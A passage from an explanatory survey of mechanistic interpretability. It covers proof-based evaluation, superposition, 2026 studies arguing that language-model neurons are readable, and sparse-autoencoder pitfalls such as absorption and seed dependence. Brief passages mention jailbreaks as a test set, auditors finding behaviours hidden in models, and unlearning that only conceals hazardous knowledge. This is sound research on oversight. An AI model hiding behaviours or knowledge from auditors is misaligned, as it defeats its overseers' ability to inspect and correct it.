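A stricter test of an explanation is what it can prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove that a particular network's accuracy, over all possible inputs, is at least some number. They judge the proof by its length, measured in calculations, and its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this proof is enormous and requires no understanding of the network. A guarantee of at least 0% takes no calculation but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and shortness as a measure of its simplicity, and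 notes that improving one tends to worsen the other.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on an easier task than modular addition, returning the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off.

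| Proof strategy | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to simplify each part of the network | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the full input. The third saves more work by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations, but the proof must then allow for the worst possible effect of whatever they leave out.

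These worst cases accumulate. Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but someone who doesn't know the signs has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the weights that determine attention. A single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, dominates the product of the weight matrices, so replacing the product with that pattern adds little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up in practice. If so, the problem could be severe in deep networks, and it affects how long a complete explanation of a large model would have to be.

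Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition. They used the rectangle explanation to prove, without running every input, that the MLP's relative error was at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5%, so even a very accurate explanation gave a loose guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations have given better bounds for modular addition and related mathematical tasks. The paper describes an attempt to extend the method with crosscoders, second networks that re-express a model's activations as features.

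ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues. ARC claimed near-full understanding only of AlgZoo networks thousands of times smaller than the one Nanda and colleagues studied, perhaps partly because it demanded proof. By the definition used here, the modular addition network is almost, but not completely, understood. Anyone can predict its answers by doing the sum, but the formula for its scores leaves 5% of their variance unexplained.

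### Why it was possible

The researchers knew exactly what function the network computed, and mathematicians had long known the identities it used. Multiplication modulo a prime shows how much this knowledge matters. Earlier work had reported that networks trained on it used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a version of the clock by looking for different waves. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The pattern appears only when the numbers are ordered by exponent. For many things language models do, nobody knows what the right order would be. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that interpreting a model that solves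 a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for that task by hand.

The small number of inputs was just as important. With only 12,769 questions, researchers could record every activation for each one and test their formulas on all of them rather than on a sample. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts.

The network had one layer, so only one round of attention and one round of neurons came between the embedding and the scores. Even so, researchers still disagree about what happens in between, and Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models would require automated methods.

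Similar mechanisms appear in larger models. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. That mechanism accounts for only a small part of what the model can do.

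## Whether single neurons carry single meanings

A simple formula describes most neurons in the modular addition network. If every neuron in a large model had such a short description, researchers could label the neurons one by one and then work out how they combine. For several years most of the field doubted this was possible, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, three studies argued that this view had been too pessimistic.

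### Cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some were easy to describe, such as curve detectors, which each respond to curved edges at one angle. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, its activation fell and that of the detector for the next angle rose. They also set the weights of a substitute detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

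A neuron labelled 4e:55 was harder to describe. It responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared a subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that united them. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

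Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector has an obvious meaning. But if two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can interpret any of them separately.

Olah and colleagues proposed that such neurons exist because mixing features saves neurons, an arrangement they called superposition. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network could already tell cars from dogs, so confusion between the two did not explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues suggested that later layers can still distinguish them as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

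### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features that InceptionV1 really uses, so this explanation was hard to check. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they chose the features themselves. The input x is a list of features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

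h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each output measures how far h points in its feature's direction. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

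Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap. If each column of W has length 1, a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the other two. This overlap is called interference. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the 0.31s but also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69. Slightly longer columns make up for that. With columns of length 1.203 and biases of −0.447, the outputs are as follows.

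| Features active at strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs a single full-strength feature perfectly. When two neighbouring features are active together, it reconstructs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the output, and feature 2, which was absent from the input, appears instead.

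This risk is worth taking when inputs are sparse, because such collisions are then rare. If each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more of the five are active together on about 8% of inputs. A network that ignored three of the features would make an error whenever at least one of those three was active, which is 27% of inputs. If each feature is active only 1% of the time, the figures are 0.1% and 3%. As features become rarer, the error from ignoring them falls in proportion to their frequency, but the error from collisions falls roughly with the square of that frequency. The pentagon causes some error even without collisions, since a lone feature of strength 0.5 comes back as 0.28. But averaged over all strengths, the squared error on a lone feature is about 0.03, compared with 0.33 for a feature that the network ignores.

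Elhage and colleagues found that without ReLU, the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, no matter how sparse the features are.

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Most concepts are also sparse. Few sentences mention Colorado or the Gospels, for example. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They also showed that small circuits for computing absolute values can share neurons, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

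### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and one hypothesis about its cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one neuron's activation is 2a + b and another's is a + 2b, where a and b are the strengths of two features. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features for two neurons, and anyone who knows these formulas can recover a and b exactly. For instance, twice the first activation minus the second is 3a.

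A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. Someone who had never heard of mammals might think that a neuron active on whales, bats and people responded to unrelated things.

The pentagon doesn't show that neurons in particular are polysemantic, either. In that network, ReLU acts on the five outputs and not on the two hidden numbers, so rotating the pentagon would leave every output unchanged. The individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream similarly have no special status. In an MLP layer, however, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training.

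Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which the network would have to use capacity to correct. Linsefors also notes that one method for splitting MLP layers into components produced fewer active components than neurons. The argument rests mainly on theory and toy models, but it implies that evidence for readable neurons would not refute superposition in general.

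### The case for neurons

The older view was still standard in 2026. In January, *NeuronScope* (2026) described many language-model neurons as responding to several distinct, often unrelated patterns. In September, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presented superposition to mathematicians as the explanation for how a network with thousands of dimensions per layer could represent millions of concepts.

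Nick Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car circuit, now rejects that interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that researchers had misread the classic examples. If the network had stored the car signal among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that combination of neurons. Cammarata found none that did, and knew of no other published circuit with this structure.

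Cammarata also attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after the network was retrained with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

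This is the strongest part of the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But it concerns image classifiers, and a language model has to handle many more rare concepts. Architecture clearly matters too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older network, neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand than those from principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. That fits Cammarata's account of older networks, but it also shows that neurons are not always readable.

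A neuron in a modern language model usually multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons far less interpretable. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, and that an OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

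The improvement comes partly from more careful analysis. One neuron in Qwen3-32B often detected that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text, so the neuron, which responded to the Titanic, seemed to have other, unrelated meanings as well. The 90% figure also depends partly on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns "recursive generalization" and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary mixing. A stricter judge might count two meanings. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with such choices and with how many weak activations the count includes.

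Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, that rise would reduce the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Removing most of the activations together therefore has little effect on ordinary predictions.

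To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They sorted similar cases into groups that they called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more influence than the rest. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

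Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which other models then used in three tests. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the removed neuron with these simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage. Models also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

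The 95% result comes from the least demanding test. A random passage is unlikely to be about Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" could distinguish most of a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones. Distinguishing them from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% result is better evidence, because the simulated activations must have the right strength, and errors affect the model's predictions. But it covers only strong activations, and more than a quarter of the restorable damage remained.

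In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, whereas researchers had usually judged a neuron by the text that activates it. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

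One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, particularly if its positive and negative activations have different uses.

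An independent group had reached a compatible conclusion earlier in the year. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons could account almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their circuits were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because neurons seemed unreadable.

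The scores from 2023 and 2026 are not measurements of the same thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects one concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it plays a single causal role
- nobody can usefully split it into smaller parts

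The "John" neuron does badly on the first criterion and well on the fourth. The paper argues that only the last two criteria define a single meaning, provided that the causal role corresponds to one variable in the model's computation. If that is right, the newer studies address a better question than the older ones. The improvement in scores still doesn't measure how much cleaner the models have become, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed.

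### Larger models and unusual text

The 92.2% figure came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

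| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. Larger models can use more neurons per token even if each neuron has one main job. The results do show that sparsity measured as a share of neurons differs from sparsity measured as a count. Explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token, to within a 2.9% rise in loss, means accounting for about twenty times as many active neurons as in the smallest.

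The original figure of 7.8% also understates the share of active neurons needed, because it excludes the neurons of one expert. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched because it is active for every token. Once its neurons are included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still well below that of the dense Gemma models.

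The router may also explain some of the unusual selectivity that neurons inside experts appear to have, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The router sorts the tokens before these neurons receive them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

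Another objection is that all these measurements depend on the text researchers feed the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model is given unfamiliar input, and that the descriptions should be tested on several kinds of text, including patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strange tokens that cause erratic behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

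Descriptions of neurons that hold on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. If a neuron had a second meaning that appeared once in every 10,000 activations, a random sample of 1,000 activations would miss it about 90% of the time. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that even seven kinds of evidence could not fully exclude a rare second use of their curve detectors. These findings don't show that the descriptions do fail on unusual text, but a result on ordinary text is weak evidence about jailbreaks, and an average such as the 2.9% rise in loss can hide large errors on rare inputs.

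### From readable neurons to a readable network

A network could still be hard to understand even if every neuron had one meaning and an accurate label. In some modular addition networks, for example, the MLP layer's computation depends on how the offsets of many neurons are spread around a circle, which no single label would reveal. Conversely, the deep network for x² has a short description even though its late neurons are hard to interpret individually.

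There are far more connections than neurons. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token, there are about 40 billion pairs in which one neuron could directly affect another in a later layer. For 14,000 neurons, there are fewer than 100 million. Most of these connections are presumably negligible, but researchers still have to identify the ones that are not.

Superposition in the residual stream makes that harder. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, connected through a stream of only 5,376 numbers. The strength of the direct connection between two neurons depends on how much the vector that one adds to the stream overlaps with the vector that the other uses to read it. With so many vectors in so few dimensions, even those of unrelated neurons will overlap somewhat, as neighbouring features do in the pentagon.

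Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study interference weights, which are connections that are either irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse. Two components that are never active together on real text may still have a large weight between them, so someone reading the weights would infer a mechanism that the model never uses. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Discarding unused connections makes a description of the model shorter, but the description then depends on the text used to identify them.

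Even the meaning of a fixed vector may depend on the strength at which it is added to a model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. These results show that a label that is correct at one strength, or for one neuron acting alone, may not be correct in general. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show that neurons normally behave this way.

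Errors in the labels could also add up. The 73% recovery figure comes from ablating a single neuron and leaving the rest of the model intact. If simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, each layer would receive the errors of the layers before it. Some of those errors might cancel, but Gross and colleagues found that this is hard to prove, even in a one-layer network.

Readable neurons are still a substantial advance for aims narrower than complete understanding. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually requires altering many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a mechanism can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than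 classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, and provided evidence that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge had only concealed it.

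## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Before the neuron studies of 2026, most researchers expected superposition, so they looked for features as directions across many neurons. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to approximate what a layer computes. Both are stand-ins, so conclusions drawn from them apply to the model only as far as they match it.

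### One activation vector, step by step

An SAE takes a vector h from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, and makes two calculations:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, E and b, gives every feature in the dictionary a strength of zero or more. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of D, by its strength and adds up the results to produce ĥ, the reconstruction of h. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has numbers. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on the residual stream of the language model Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per token.

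Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original vector.

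Suppose h has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and b and c are zero. For h = (−1, 2), the encoder computes:

- feature 1: −1, which ReLU turns into 0
- feature 2: 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2
- feature 3: 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0

Only feature 2 is active. The decoder returns 2.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.32, 1.76), which misses h by (0.32, 0.24), a squared error of 0.16. Two features with strengths of 0.5 and 2.5 could rebuild h exactly, but whether that would lower the total loss depends on λ.

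| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2.2, 0 | (−1.32, 1.76) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 0, 2.0, 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 0 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

With a small penalty, the exact two-feature version has the lowest loss. With a larger penalty, using a single feature gives a lower loss. The loss is lowest when that feature's strength is 2.0, although 2.2 fits the vector more closely, a side effect researchers call shrinkage. Training could produce this result by giving feature 2 a bias of −0.2.

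Newer designs avoid shrinkage. A top-k SAE has no penalty on strength and keeps only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero, and leaves strengths above it unchanged. In the original design, as Barez and colleagues explain, developers fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by doubling the length of each direction and halving the strengths, without making anything sparser.

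### From directions to labels

Training gives each feature a direction but not a label, so researchers collect passages in which the feature is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test whether a model given this description can predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats each label as a hypothesis. It considers the evidence strong only if the label also distinguishes the feature from similar ones and holds up against near-miss examples chosen to disprove it.

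In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) showed that the method could work on a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion of the model's activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of the SAE's features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was as specific to Arabic, and the neuron most similar to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. These last two tests matter because the SAE was trained only on activations,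 not on their effect on the output.

The human rater gave the median sample from a feature 12 out of 14 for interpretability, compared with 0 for the median neuron. But the labels did not fully explain the layer. Testing how much of the layer they explained would require a language model to simulate every feature from its label. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

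Within about a year, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled SAEs to their companies' production models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Google has since released a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models. The basic method hardly changed, so the larger SAEs had the same faults.

### Transcoders

An SAE can show which features are present at some point in a model, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input x:

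z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Dz + c ≈ MLP(x)

A transcoder uses almost the same formulas as an SAE but has a different target. Suppose an MLP layer turns (−1, 2) into (0, 3). An SAE on the layer's input is trained to reproduce (−1, 2), while a transcoder receives (−1, 2) and is trained to produce (0, 3). Each transcoder feature therefore connects a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output. This makes transcoders, particularly versions that span several layers, useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. According to Barez and colleagues, published comparisons find transcoders at least as good as SAEs for analysing MLP layers.

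However, a transcoder may produce the same output as the layer by a different method, just as the shallow and deep networks for x² do. Accurate imitation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a transcoder to explain a layer.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE trained on a language model reconstructs the model's activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with reconstructions from the 4,096-feature dictionary, the loss rose by 21% of the amount it would rise if the activations were removed entirely. The largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5%. They warned against using such figures to judge how much of the layer they had explained, because each further gain may require many more rare features.

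*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear formula can partly predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation, so the error is not just noise. The paper proposes that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned, which would also explain why the predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow. The SAE also introduces some error of its own.

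Reconstruction error can also distort experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to remove feature 2 from h = (−1, 2) in the example above. Setting its strength to zero and passing on the reconstruction gives (0, 0), which deletes both the feature and everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the feature's contribution:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of strengths. The result is (0.32, 0.24), so the part the SAE missed stays in place. The new vector may still be one the model would never produce, but the experiment no longer mixes two changes.

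An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, the top-k design, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common.

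The top-k SAEs had an advantage because Korznikov and colleagues set k to the true number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which raising k from 20 to 50 cut recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%. Nobody knows the right k for a real language model, or whether a single value would suit every token.

### Splitting, absorption and the random seed

The features that an SAE finds depend on how many it has room for. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features, it split into three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after decoding the strings. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for. But it also means that the model may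 have no fixed number of base64 features, only a number that depends on how many features the SAE has room for.

Absorption is a more serious problem, because it makes a feature's label wrong. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Using both features adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector at strength 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. Training a top-k SAE favors absorption for a similar reason, since combining the two frees a place for another feature. Using the S feature as a detector would therefore miss "short", even though the model still represents its first letter.

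Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one of these smaller dictionaries had appeared in none of the others.

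Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on unseen text. Any single dictionary is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features, so a researcher who fails to find a feature cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) have since made these results less worrying in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

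Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. The unstable features mostly responded to details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

The unstable features also had structure. Their directions differed between runs but lay largely within the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the features most likely to recur across runs. After brief tuning, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary SAEs and reconstructed the activations about as well. This is a practical way to reduce dependence on the seed, but it doesn't determine which directions within the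 shared region the model uses, if it uses particular ones at all.

### Plausible features in random networks

A good label may describe the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models could not predict text, but for the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels' automated scores were similar to those for the trained model. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual starting vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

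Even a random network turns the same word into related vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tested a shuffled version of their one-layer model and found many such features, for tokens such as "span" and "file", but little else they could interpret. Heap and colleagues also found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

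The result therefore shows that a high average score cannot establish that a feature reflects something learned, because the score measures only whether a description matches the inputs that activate the feature. This does not mean that the features of trained models are illusory. The features that matter most for understanding a language model are those a random network does not have, and an average over thousands of features can hide how many such features there are.

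Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on the SAE itself. They froze parts of it at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on three standard tests.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
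| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs were only partly random. In the version with limited movement, each direction could still turn by up to 37°, which leaves considerable room for learning. But if these restrictions on training barely lower the scores, the tests are poor evidence that full training has found the model's own features.

### Tests against simpler methods

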